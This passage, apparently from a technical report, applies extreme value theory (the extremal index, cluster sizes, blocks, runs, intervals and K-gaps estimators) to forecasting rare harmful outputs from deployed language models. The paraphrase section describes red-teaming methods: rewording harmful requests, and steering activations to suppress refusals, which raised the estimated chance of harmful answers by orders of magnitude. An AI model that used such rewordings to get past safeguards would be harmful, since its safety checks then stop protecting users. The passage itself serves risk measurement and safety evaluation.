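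O'Brien's probability is one divided by the mean cluster size because every cluster has exactly one last exceedance. If 1,000 exceedances form 200 clusters, the mean size is 1,000/200 = 5, and 200 of the exceedances are the last in their cluster. A randomly chosen exceedance is therefore the last in its cluster with probability 200/1,000 = 1/5. The factor on n is θ because a sequence has no exceedances exactly when it has no clusters, and there are only θ times as many clusters as exceedances.

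O'Brien's version often makes the index easy to calculate. For max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁), exceedances of a high threshold come in pairs, and half of them are the second of a pair and so end their cluster, which gives θ = 1/2. In the max-autoregressive process, an observation above a high threshold u is more than y times as large as u with probability close to 1/y. The next observation exceeds u if the fraction α carried over from the current one is still above u. This happens when the current observation is above u/α, which has probability close to α. A new high draw at the next step is unlikely enough to ignore. Each exceedance therefore ends its cluster with probability 1 − α, so θ = 1 − α, and a cluster has exactly j exceedances with probability (1 − α)αʲ⁻¹.

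The index of the scores can differ from the index of the failures. Suppose again that users send every prompt five times, that a few prompts have an elicitation probability of 0.01, and that the rest never fail. The scores have θ = 0.2. But when a risky prompt produces at least one failure, its five copies produce about 1.02 failures on average, so the failures have an index of about 0.98. If the elicitation probability were 0.9, the average would be about 4.5 failures and the index about 0.22. When elicitation probabilities are low, an index computed from prompt similarity alone could therefore greatly overstate how much the failures cluster.

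"Mean cluster size" here means an average over clusters, with each cluster counted once. *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* (2022) warns against using the size of the cluster around a randomly chosen exceedance, because larger clusters contain more exceedances and are therefore chosen more often. If half of the clusters have one exceedance and half have nine, the mean size is 5 and θ = 0.2. But a random exceedance belongs to a cluster of nine 90% of the time, so the average size of its cluster is 8.2. An incident team that starts from one reported failure and counts all the failures in its cluster would be estimating the larger number. The two averages also differ in the edit trees in WildChat.

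### When the mean cluster size misleads

Even the right average over clusters can fail to equal 1/θ in the limit. Smith (1988), in *A counterexample concerning the extremal index*, constructed a sequence that picks a random level, stays there for a random number of steps, and then picks a new level independently. If the level lies between m and m + 1, for a whole number m, the sequence stays for

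- one step, with probability (m − 1)/m
- m + 1 steps, with probability 1/m

The mean stay is two steps at every level, and θ is 1/2. But long stays become rarer and longer as the level rises. At m = 1,000, 999 stays in 1,000 last one step, and one lasts 1,001 steps. As the threshold rises, the chance of seeing a long stay tends to zero, and the limiting process consists only of single exceedances. Its mean cluster size is 1, although 1/θ is 2.

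The limit leaves out half of the exceedances. At m = 1,000, the single long stay contributes 1,001 of every 2,000 exceedances on average. Abadi and colleagues call this an escape of mass and explain it as a mixture of ordinary behavior and behavior that would have an index of zero on its own. They also show that 1/θ is still the correct mean cluster size if one computes the mean at each finite threshold before taking the limit. O'Brien's probability is also correct here, because about half of the exceedances occur alone and nearly all the others are followed by another.

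Smith comments that there may be little anyone can do about the problem in practice. In Smith's sequence at m = 1,000, a log with 200 clusters would contain only clusters of size one about 82% of the time, and an analyst who saw such a log would naturally conclude that failures don't cluster. Robert (2009) excludes such cases in *Inference for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values* by assuming that the number of exceedances has a bounded moment of order higher than two. This keeps extremely large clusters from accounting for a lasting share of the total, but an analyst can't confirm the assumption from a short log.

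### The number of exceedances

For independent observations, the number of exceedances in a long sequence approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, unrelated events, with mean τ. Leadbetter showed that when exceedances cluster, the clusters still occur like unrelated events, with an average of θτ clusters per sequence.

Each cluster then adds its own random number of exceedances. Hsing, Hüsler and Leadbetter (1988), in *On the Exceedance Point Process for a Stationary Sequence*, proved that, under a somewhat stronger condition on distant stretches, any limiting process of exceedances must have this form. Its name is the *compound Poisson process*. Robert writes the total count as

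N = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K

where K, the number of clusters, is Poisson with mean θτ, and the cluster sizes S₁, S₂, … are independent of K and of each other. If the mean cluster size is 1/θ, the mean of N is θτ × 1/θ = τ, the same as without clustering. The variance is θτ × E[S²], which increases with the square of the cluster sizes.

The index determines the mean of S but not the rest of its distribution. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (Borovkov and Novak, 2010) shows that every probability distribution on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … is the limiting cluster size distribution of some stationary sequence. The next table compares three cases, all with one expected exceedance. The "always pairs" case is max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁), and the "varying sizes" case is the max-autoregressive process with α = 0.5.

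| | Independent (θ = 1) | Always pairs (θ = 0.5) | Varying sizes (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceedance | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| Exactly one | 37% | 0% | 15% |
| Exactly two | 18% | 30% | 9% |
| Three or more | 8% | 9% | 15% |
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two clustered cases have the same chance of no exceedance because that chance depends only on θτ. The chances of other counts differ, so a developer who wants to know the chance of three or more failures needs the distribution of cluster sizes as well as the index.

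### The largest score

Suppose the maximum of n independent draws from a distribution F, suitably rescaled, approaches a distribution G as n grows. With the same rescaling, the maximum of the dependent sequence approaches G^θ. Leadbetter showed that for θ > 0, G^θ is always a shifted and stretched copy of G, so the index does not change the shape of the limiting distribution.

The calculation is short if one writes the three families of extreme value distributions as a single formula with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ:

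G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

A positive ξ gives a heavy upper tail, a negative ξ gives a finite upper limit, and the Gumbel family is the case ξ = 0. Raising G to the power θ multiplies the bracketed term by θ inside the exponential. Moving θ into the bracket turns it into a factor θ^(−ξ), and collecting terms gives the same formula with

- the same shape, ξ
- a new scale, σθ^ξ
- a new location, μ − (σ/ξ)(1 − θ^ξ)

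In the Gumbel case, where G(x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/σ)), the scale also stays the same and only the location changes, from μ to μ + σ log θ. Since θ is at most 1, log θ is zero or negative, so the distribution of the maximum shifts down unless θ = 1.

An analyst therefore can't estimate θ from the maxima alone. The worst scores from many weeks would look the same whether the queries were independent with a lower location parameter or clustered with a higher one. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst also needs the distribution of single scores.

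The shift is often moderate because it depends on the logarithm of θ. The invented line with a = −5 and b = −16.5 corresponds to a Gumbel scale of 0.2. For a million independent queries, the worst query's elicitation probability stays below about 0.18 in 37% of cases. With θ = 0.2, the score at this 37% level falls by 0.32, which lowers the probability to about 0.09, the same as for 200,000 independent queries.

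*Weak Convergence of a Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Berghaus and Bücher, 2016) uses a form of the result that applies to any continuous F. The quantity 1 − F(Mₙ) is the share of all possible queries that would score higher than the worst one in the deployment. Multiplied by n, this share approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. On average, then, about one in a million of all possible queries would score higher than the worst of a million independent queries. With θ = 0.2, about five in a million would.

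The second-highest score and those below it don't follow so simple a rule. Welsch (1972), in *Limit Laws for Extreme Order Statistics From Strong-Mixing Processes*, found that under dependence they can have limiting distributions that never occur for independent observations. The second-highest score stays at or below uₙ if there is at most one exceedance, and in the limit this has probability

e^(−θτ) × (1 + θτ × P(S = 1))

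For the three cases in the table, it comes to 74%, 61% and 76%. Clustering can therefore move the second-highest score in either direction, even with the same θ. The Gumbel-tail line depends on more than the top score, so the index alone isn't enough to work out how far related evaluation queries distort the line.

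## Does correlation between queries mean that failures cluster?

Correlated queries do not necessarily produce clustered failures. Correlation measures how two scores vary together over their whole range, and most scores lie far below any threshold of interest. The extremal index depends only on the highest scores, so two sequences can have the same correlation between neighboring scores and very different extremal indexes.

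The sequence max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁) has an extremal index of 1/2. The rank correlation between neighboring scores, which is calculated from their ranks rather than their values, is 3/7, or about 0.43. A Gaussian sequence can have the same rank correlation between neighbors but an extremal index of 1.

Exceedances can also cluster when the correlation is zero. Suppose every draw is a positive number that appears twice in a row, and a separate fair coin toss decides the sign of each copy. The tosses make the two copies uncorrelated. But when a draw is larger than a high threshold, each copy has a 50% chance of exceeding it. At least one copy exceeds the threshold 75% of the time, and the expected number of exceedances is one, so the mean cluster size is 1/0.75 = 4/3 and θ = 3/4.

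### Gaussian scores

A sequence is Gaussian if every finite set of its observations has a joint normal distribution. In the autoregressive sequence Xᵢ = φXᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ with Gaussian draws, observations j steps apart have correlation φʲ, but the extremal index is 1 even when φ is close to 1.

Berman proved a general version of this result in 1964. Let rⱼ be the correlation between observations j steps apart in a stationary Gaussian sequence. If

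rⱼ × log j → 0 as j grows,

the maximum has the same limiting distribution as the maximum of independent observations. The condition restricts only distant observations. With φ = 0.99, the product is still about 1.7 at 100 steps, but at 1,000 steps it is 0.0003.

*The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables* (Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss, 1996) reports that Mittal and Ylvisaker later showed that Berman's condition is nearly necessary. *Conditions for the convergence in distribution of stationary normal processes* (Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén, 1978) weakened the condition slightly, so that the product may be large at some distances as long as there aren't too many such distances.

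*Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) extends the result from Gaussian scores to scores with any continuous distribution, provided that the sequence comes from applying an increasing function to a Gaussian sequence that meets Berman's condition. An increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, so the same observations exceed the correspondingly transformed threshold. Scores with a perfectly straight Gumbel tail can therefore have an index of 1 or far below 1, and we can't tell which from the distribution of the evaluation scores alone.

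### Tail dependence

The property that matters for neighboring scores is *tail dependence*. It concerns the probability that one score exceeds a threshold, given that the other does:

χ(u) = P(X₂ > u | X₁ > u)

Two scores are tail dependent if χ(u) tends to a value above zero as u rises to the top of the distribution. For neighboring scores in the sequence max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁), χ(u) tends to 1/2, because half of all high scores come from a large Zᵢ, which the next score also includes.

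For two Gaussian scores with correlation r, χ(u) tends to zero unless r is exactly 1. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, and X₁ is just above a high threshold u. Then X₂ has a mean of about ru and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). To exceed u as well, it has to land (1 − r)u above its mean. In standard deviations, that is

u × √((1 − r)/(1 + r))

A high first score raises the expected second score by only a fraction of its own height. The remaining distance to the threshold u grows in proportion to u, so the chance of a second exceedance falls toward zero as u rises.

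With r = 0.9, χ(u) falls toward zero slowly. It is 54% at the level that one score in a hundred exceeds, 44% at one in a thousand, 26% at one in a million, and 16% at one in a billion.

θ can be below 1 even if χ(u) vanishes for neighboring queries. A user might return to the same topic hundreds of times, with a small chance of a second exceedance each time, and those chances could add up. Leadbetter's condition D′(uₙ) rules out this buildup, and in a Gaussian sequence Berman's condition is enough to prevent it.

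### Clusters below the limit

An extremal index of 1 describes the limit as the threshold rises, but a log contains exceedances only of thresholds well below that limit. Hsing and his coauthors illustrate the difference with a simulated autoregressive sequence of 5,000 observations and φ = 0.7. They plot only the values above 1.4, about 8% of the total, and these clearly cluster.

They therefore derived an approximate index for a sequence of finite length n, with a threshold near the level that one observation in n exceeds. After an exceedance, the next scores behave roughly like a random walk that drifts downward, and the index is the probability that the walk never comes back above the threshold. For the autoregressive sequence, it is

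P(E/2 + √z × (W₁ + … + W_k) ≤ kz for every k ≥ 1), with z = (1 − φ) log n

Here E is a standard exponential variable that represents how far the first score overshoots the threshold. The steps W₁, W₂, … are independent standard normal variables, and kz is the downward drift after k steps. The next table lists some of the values Hsing and colleagues computed.

| Length n | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.7 | φ = 0.9 |
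|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.752 | 0.611 | 0.314 |
| 1,000 | 0.935 | 0.841 | 0.530 |
| 50,000 | 0.982 | 0.925 | 0.671 |

The approximate index depends on φ and n only through z, so the published values also apply to much longer sequences. For example, z is the same for φ = 0.9 and a million observations as for φ = 0.8 and a thousand, where the published index is 0.734. With φ = 0.9, the index would reach about 0.9 only after a trillion observations.

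This approximate index also predicts the maximum better than the limiting value of 1 does. For φ = 0.7 and n = 1,000, a forecast that assumed independence misstated the probability of an event involving the maximum by up to 0.085, compared with up to 0.035 for a forecast that used the approximate index.

Rootzén (1981), in *The Rate of Convergence of Extremes of Stationary Normal Sequences*, derived how quickly the error of the independence forecast shrinks. If r is the largest correlation between any two observations, the error is roughly of the order

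(1/n)^((1 − r)/(1 + r))

The exponent is 1/3 for r = 0.5 but only 1/19 for r = 0.9. With the full bound's logarithmic factor included, going from a thousand observations to a million divides the leading term by about 13 when r = 0.5 and by 2 when r = 0.9. Rootzén concludes that the independence forecast is reasonably accurate as long as the largest correlation isn't too close to one. Rewordings of a single question may well be too strongly correlated for the forecast to be accurate.

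An index measured at a finite threshold u, written θ(u), can therefore rise with u. Suppose an analyst measures 0.530 at the one-in-a-thousand level and uses it to forecast the chance that a million queries will include an exceedance of the one-in-a-million level. The forecast is 41%. If the scores follow the Gaussian sequence with φ = 0.9, the index at the higher level is 0.734 and the chance is about 52%. Using the limiting value, θ = 1, gives 63%, which is too high.

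If the scores had come from a sequence like max(Zᵢ, Zᵢ₋₁), the measured index would have stayed near 1/2 at every high threshold. Both kinds of sequence can produce clusters at a moderate threshold, so clusters at one such threshold don't show whether the clustering will fade at higher ones. Assuming the Gaussian pattern without checking is risky. Hashorva, Peng and Weng, who study the joint extremes of Gaussian sequences, warn that a bivariate normal model will seriously underestimate how often extremes occur together in practice.

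### The error of an average

Researchers who adjust model evaluations for related questions usually want to know how precisely the test measures an average score. Correlation is the right statistic for that purpose. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two scores from the same group, such as the scores on two questions about one passage.

Suppose n scores with variance σ² fall into independent groups of m. The sum of one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m scores varies by itself and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ². Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

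(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the *design effect*. It is 1 when ρ = 0, so the grouping doesn't matter, and m when ρ = 1, so each group counts as a single observation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this kind of adjustment for language model evaluations, using *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of scores in the same group, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the mean. It then adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the usual squared standard error. Because it uses these products instead of an estimate of ρ, it also works when groups differ in size.

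Miller compared the two standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10. Since the design effect is the square of this ratio, the 2,500 MGSM questions give an average about as precise as 700 independent questions would. The implied intraclass correlation for MGSM is about 0.28.

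Software now makes the adjustment easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups, such as repeated answers to the same question.

The design effect doesn't apply to extremes. For a long autoregressive sequence with φ = 0.9, the variance of the average is 19 times as large as under independence, so a million observations are equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones for estimating the mean. If the draws are Gaussian, the same million are equivalent to about 734,000 independent ones for predicting the maximum. An analyst who used 53,000 to forecast the worst query would greatly overstate the effect of dependence.

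### Identical retries

Retries are the simplest case of correlated queries whose failures may or may not cluster. Suppose users send every prompt m times, each in a fresh chat, and the model samples a new answer each time. If p is the elicitation probability of a randomly chosen prompt, then its average E[p] is the marginal failure rate.

1. A group of m retries produces m × E[p] failures on average.
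2. A prompt with elicitation probability p gets through all m attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that a random group contains at least one failure is therefore E[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ].
3. The mean cluster size is the first quantity divided by the second. One over the mean cluster size gives an effective index for the outputs:

   θ_eff = E[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / (m × E[p])

θ_eff is close to 1 if every prompt's elicitation probability is far below 1/m, and it equals 1/m if prompts either always fail or never do.

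Suppose a million queries come in 100,000 groups of ten, with a marginal failure rate of one in a million. The expected number of failures is one, no matter how the risk is spread over the prompts.

| Prompts that can fail | Elicitation probability | θ_eff | Chance of any failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.000001 | about 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 48% | 2.1 |
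| One in a million | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.5 |

In the middle row, a risky prompt fails at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The 100,000 groups contain one risky prompt on average, so the expected number of groups with a failure is 0.65. The chance of at least one such group is therefore 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%.

All three rows have the same amount of repetition, so measuring repetition doesn't distinguish them. Sampling each prompt only once doesn't either, because a random prompt fails with probability one in a million in every row. To choose between a forecast of 63% and one of 9.5%, a developer has to learn how elicitation probabilities vary between prompts, for example by sampling the same prompts many times.

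The design effect gives a different correction here too. For rare failures, the intraclass correlation is close to E[p²]/E[p], which is 0.1 in the middle row, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen failure, since each of the other nine attempts has a 10% chance of failing too. The extremal index instead uses the average size over all clusters, which is about 1.5. Dividing the million queries by 1.9 would give a 41% chance of at least one failure instead of 48%.

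The calculation assumes that each of the ten outputs is freshly sampled. If the service replays a stored answer instead, all ten pass or fail together and θ_eff is 0.1 in every row. The calculation also assumes that every group has the same number of attempts. If the number varies, the numerator and denominator must be averaged over groups of different sizes, and the result depends on whether risky prompts get more attempts than others, as they tend to after refusals.

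Forecasting the worst-query risk requires a different index, because repeating a prompt never raises that risk. For this forecast, the million queries count as 100,000 draws in every row, so the index is 0.1.

Aggregate risk rises with repetition. If users sent each of the 100,000 prompts only once, the chance of any failure would be about 9.5% in every row. With ten attempts per prompt, it rises to 63% in the first row and 48% in the second, and stays at 9.5% only when the risky prompts always fail. Applying the index of 0.1 from the worst-query forecast to the outputs would give 9.5% for the first row, less than a sixth of the true 63%.

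### Paraphrases

Rewording a query can change its elicitation probability, so a set of paraphrases can raise the worst-query risk as well as the aggregate risk. To measure how large the change can be, Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each harmful request in their study. They did not instruct Grok-3 to look for wordings that would get past a refusal, so the paraphrases were not adversarial. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

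Many of the elicitation probabilities were too small to measure by sampling the model directly, so the team sampled from a copy whose internal activations they had shifted to make refusals less likely. They weighted each harmful answer by how much less probable it was under the original model. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from a few hundred samples.

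Rewrites changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 0.00000093 and 0.19. The smallest estimates are hard to verify, since even 10,000 direct samples would probably contain no harmful answer. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the change.

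A direct check suggests that the effect is real. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful answer. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated share of groups of 25 unrelated requests that would produce at least one, if each request had the same chance as an original.

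| Model | Original | Worst rewrite | 25 unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns would be about equal if rewrites behaved like identical copies, and the worst rewrite would come close to the last column if they behaved like unrelated requests. The measured values lie in between, equivalent to about five to eight unrelated requests per family of 25.

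This estimate could be too low or too high. The team sampled only the worst rewrite for this check, and the other 24 would have added some harmful answers, so a family may count as more than eight requests. However, the original wordings come from a public benchmark, and if developers trained their models to refuse those exact wordings, the originals are unusually safe and the rewrites look more varied than they are.

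Some rewrites also soften the request. One original asks for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a store into a refund. Its rewrite leaves out the trick and asks how to proceed legally. Some of the variation within a family may therefore come from small changes in meaning.

So a family of 25 paraphrases is equivalent to more than one independent query but fewer than 25, and counting similar texts doesn't show how many. The number may also change with the threshold. At a threshold of one harmful answer in 100 samples, a family might count as six or seven independent queries, but if its scores follow the Gaussian pattern, it would count as more at higher thresholds. Analysts therefore have to estimate the extremal index from the scores or failures, preferably at more than one threshold.

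## How is the extremal index estimated from a log of failures?

An analyst who knew which failures belonged to the same cluster could estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of failures. But a log records only the positions of the failures, and the standard estimators differ mainly in how they infer clusters from those positions.

Take an invented log of 1,200 queries, of which twelve failed, at positions

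120, 121, 122, 362, 363, 393, 395, 396, 1006, 1007, 1008, 1103

The 1% failure rate is far higher than the rates that worry developers, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. For now, we assume that all the queries come from one source, so that queries next to each other in the log were also sent close together in time and for similar purposes.

### Blocks and runs

The *blocks estimator* cuts the log into blocks of r queries and treats all failures in a block as one cluster:

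θ̂ = (number of blocks with a failure) / (number of failures)

With r = 100, the failures fall into four of the twelve blocks, so θ̂ = 4/12, or 0.33. With r = 20, a boundary falls between positions 120 and 121, which splits the first group, and the estimate rises to 0.50. With r = 200, the last four failures share a block, and the estimate drops to 0.25.

Long blocks can contain more than one cluster. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, use a formula that allows for this. In theory, a block with τ expected exceedances has none with probability of about e^(−θτ). Solving for θ gives

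θ̂ = −log(share of blocks without a failure) / (average number of failures per block)

For r = 100, eight of the twelve blocks have no failure and the average is one failure per block, so θ̂ = −log(8/12) = 0.41.

Robert and his coauthors also slide the block along the log one query at a time, which gives 1,101 overlapping blocks of 100 queries instead of 12 separate ones. The next table shows the results of all three versions for the example.

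| Block length r | Simple count | Logarithm, separate blocks | Logarithm, sliding blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Overlapping blocks share most of their queries, so all 1,101 of them together hold less than 92 times as much information as the 12 non-overlapping ones. But the sliding version doesn't depend on where the first block starts. Robert and colleagues proved that it has the smaller variance in large samples, and that no weighted average of the two versions does better.

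The *runs estimator* has no fixed boundaries. It starts a new cluster whenever the distance from one failure to the next is greater than r, the *run length*. Equivalently, it counts the failures that have no other failure in the next r queries:

θ̂ = (number of failures followed by r queries without a failure) / (number of failures)

This estimates O'Brien's probability that an exceedance is the last in its cluster, using the observed fraction of exceedances that are. In a financial example from *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, grouping 429 exceedances with a run length of 10 gives 134 clusters, so the estimate is 134/429, or about 0.31.

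In the invented log, a run length of 10 gives five clusters and an estimate of 0.42. A run length of 50 joins the failures at 363 and 393, which leaves four clusters and an estimate of 0.33. The positions alone don't show whether those two failures belong together, so an estimate from this method means little without its run length. Gilleland's *extremalindex {extRemes}* documents an R function that returns the run length and the number of clusters together with the estimate.

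### The intervals estimator

Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, warn that the choice of declustering scheme often has a significant effect on the results. Their own method reverses the usual order: it estimates θ first and forms the clusters afterwards. It uses the interexceedance times T, or gaps, which in the example are

1, 1, 240, 1, 30, 2, 1, 610, 1, 1, 95

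Multiply every gap by the probability of an exceedance, so that the average scaled gap is 1. As the threshold rises, exceedances become rarer and the distances inside a cluster shrink toward zero on this scale. The distances between clusters do not. A cluster has 1/θ exceedances on average, and a long gap follows only the last of them, so a random gap is a long one with probability θ. Because clusters occur like unrelated events, the long gaps follow an exponential distribution. Their mean must be 1/θ, or the average over all gaps would not be 1. In the limit, then, a scaled gap is

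- zero, with probability 1 − θ
- exponential with rate θ, with probability θ

The estimator follows from the first two moments of this distribution.

1. The mean of a scaled gap is θ × 1/θ = 1.
2. An exponential variable with rate θ has a mean square of 2/θ², so the mean square of a scaled gap is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ.
3. The squared mean divided by the mean square is θ/2. The scaling cancels in this ratio, so the same holds for the original gaps, and θ = 2 × E[T]²/E[T²].

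With N exceedances there are N − 1 gaps, and replacing the expectations with averages gives

θ̂ = 2(ΣT)² / ((N − 1) × ΣT²)

For the example this is 0.40. Real gaps are whole numbers, however, and those inside a cluster are at least 1 instead of 0. If any gap is longer than 2, the usual version of the estimator corrects for this:

θ̂ = 2(Σ(T − 1))² / ((N − 1) × Σ(T − 1)(T − 2))

The correction is exact if the chance that a gap exceeds k steps is θqᵏ for every k ≥ 1, where q is a number just below 1. This is the whole-number counterpart of the limit law. In that case E[T − 1] = θq/(1 − q) and E[(T − 1)(T − 2)] = 2θq²/(1 − q)², and twice the square of the first divided by the second is θ. In the example the sums are 972 and 436,708, so

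θ̂ = 2 × 972² / (11 × 436,708) = 0.39

The estimate then determines the number of clusters, which is one plus the whole part of θ̂(N − 1), here 1 + 4 = 5. The four longest gaps (610, 240, 95 and 30) separate the clusters, which have sizes 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1. A run length of 10 would have produced the same clusters, but this method doesn't require the analyst to choose one.

The method's weakness is that it squares the gaps, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest ones. The gap of 610 contributes 85% of the sum in the denominator. If that gap had been 1,010 queries, the estimate would have been 0.32, even though the clusters would be the same. The formula can also give values above 1, as Ferro and Coelho (2005) note in the documentation for their code, and analysts usually replace such values with 1.

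### The K-gaps likelihood

The limit law also gives a likelihood, which uses the whole distribution of the gaps instead of two moments. A gap of zero contributes 1 − θ. A positive scaled gap s contributes θ × θe^(−θs), the probability that a gap falls between clusters multiplied by the density of such gaps at s. But no gap in a real log is zero, so maximizing the likelihood as written would count all eleven gaps in the example as gaps between clusters and give θ = 1, as it would for any other log.

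Süveges solved this problem in 2007 by subtracting 1 from every gap, so that adjacent exceedances have a gap of zero. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, extended the method to any whole number K. They replace each gap T with the *K-gap* S = max(T − K, 0), which makes every gap of K steps or fewer count as zero. If N_C of the K-gaps are positive and A is the sum of all K-gaps multiplied by the exceedance rate, the log-likelihood is

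(N − 1 − N_C) × log(1 − θ) + 2N_C × log θ − Aθ

Setting its derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation, and the estimate is the smaller root of

Aθ² − (N − 1 + N_C + A)θ + 2N_C = 0

For K = 2 in the example, four K-gaps are positive (238, 28, 608 and 93). They sum to 967, so with an exceedance rate of 0.01, A is 9.67. The equation is 9.67θ² − 24.67θ + 8 = 0, and its smaller root is 0.38.

K has much the same role as a run length, and the estimate depends on it. With K = 1, the gap between positions 393 and 395 counts as a gap between clusters, and the estimate rises to 0.47. For every K from 2 to 10, it stays between 0.38 and 0.39. At K = 50, it is 0.31.

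Unlike the runs estimator, the likelihood comes with a test for whether K and the threshold are suitable. The slope and the curvature of the log-likelihood each give an estimate of how much information the data contain about θ, and if the model is right, the two estimates agree apart from sampling error. Süveges and Davison compare them for a grid of thresholds and values of K, and avoid combinations for which the estimates differ too much.

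In their simulations, the reference distribution for this test was accurate with 80 or more exceedances. With fewer, the test tended to miss bad choices. The test is still in use. The 2026 review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* applies it to rainfall data from Padua for K from 1 to 3.

### The highest score in each block

If every query has a continuous score, such as an estimated elicitation probability, the analyst doesn't need a threshold. *An efficient semiparametric maxima estimator of the extremal index* (Northrop, 2015) proposes a method that works roughly as follows.

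1. Cut the log into blocks of b queries, separate or sliding, and find the highest score in each.
2. For each of these maxima, find the share of queries in the log that score higher, and multiply it by b.
3. Divide 1 by the average of these products.

The method works because, for long blocks, each product approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. Suppose b = 100 and 30 of the 1,200 queries score higher than the highest-scoring query in one block. The share is 2.5%, so the product is 100 × 0.025 = 2.5. If the products average 2.5 over all blocks, θ̂ is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

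Northrop leaves a block's own queries out of the comparison in step 2, since none of them can score higher than the block's maximum. His formula also uses −log F in place of 1 − F, which makes little difference for high scores. Berghaus and Bücher proved that the two forms are equivalent in large samples. They also derived the estimator's large-sample distribution, which Northrop had not attempted. The sliding version again has the smaller variance.

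The method uses only the order of the scores, so probabilities and their logarithms give the same estimate. The only tuning choice is the block length b, which also determines which part of the tail the estimate describes. The highest score in a block of 100 queries is typically around the level that one query in a hundred exceeds. Measuring clustering at the one-in-a-million level would therefore require many blocks of about a million queries each.

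### How the estimators compare

Süveges and Davison simulated 1,000 series from each of three processes whose extremal index is known. With a suitable K, their estimator generally had less bias and a smaller overall error than the intervals estimator in series of 30,000 observations.

The choice of K mattered most for one of the three processes, an autoregressive series that swings up and down with a period of about six steps, so a high value tends to return six steps later. Süveges and Davison used K = 6 for it. When Northrop repeated the simulation, K = 5 gave relatively large bias and variability, because a gap of six then counts as the start of a new cluster. For the other two processes, changing K by one made little difference.

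Northrop's estimator performed about as well as the threshold methods. But for autocorrelated Gaussian scores, the index approaches its limit of 1 slowly, and every estimator gave estimates below 1 even with 30,000 observations.

Northrop also tested how the error depends on the block length, using 500 series of 4,900 observations each from a max-autoregressive process with θ = 0.5. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.023 with sliding blocks of 20 observations and 0.088 with blocks of 245. A standard error formula that treats the overlapping blocks as independent gave about 0.007 in both cases, which is too small by a factor of three for the short blocks and twelve for the long ones.

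On real data, the methods can agree fairly well. Northrop analyzed 2,894 sea-surge heights from Newlyn in Cornwall and estimated θ at 0.24, with a standard error of just under 0.03. An earlier analysis of the same data with the intervals estimator gave 0.22, with a standard error of 0.05. Both estimates imply an average cluster size of between four and five exceedances.

These comparisons use much more data than a log of rare failures would contain. In the simulations with 30,000 observations, the threshold methods used 300 to 1,500 exceedances.

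### What twelve failures can tell

The estimates for the invented log range from about 0.3 to 0.5 across reasonable settings, but the sampling error is larger than that spread. The K-gaps likelihood with K = 2 gives an approximate 95% interval for θ from 0.19 to 0.63, or a mean cluster size from 1.6 to 5.4. The large-sample formulas of Robert and colleagues give a similar answer. With blocks of 100 and the five clusters found above, the standard error is about 0.11 for separate blocks and 0.09 for sliding ones. All these formulas assume far more than twelve exceedances, so the true uncertainty could easily be larger.

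Even if the clusters were known exactly, an estimate from only a few of them would be imprecise, because cluster sizes vary. Suppose the sizes follow the geometric distribution of the max-autoregressive process, with θ = 0.4. The average size of m observed clusters then has a relative standard error of √(0.6/m), which is 35% for five clusters. Reducing it to 10% takes 60 clusters, or about 150 failures. At a marginal failure rate of one in a million, a log would need about 150 million queries to contain that many failures.

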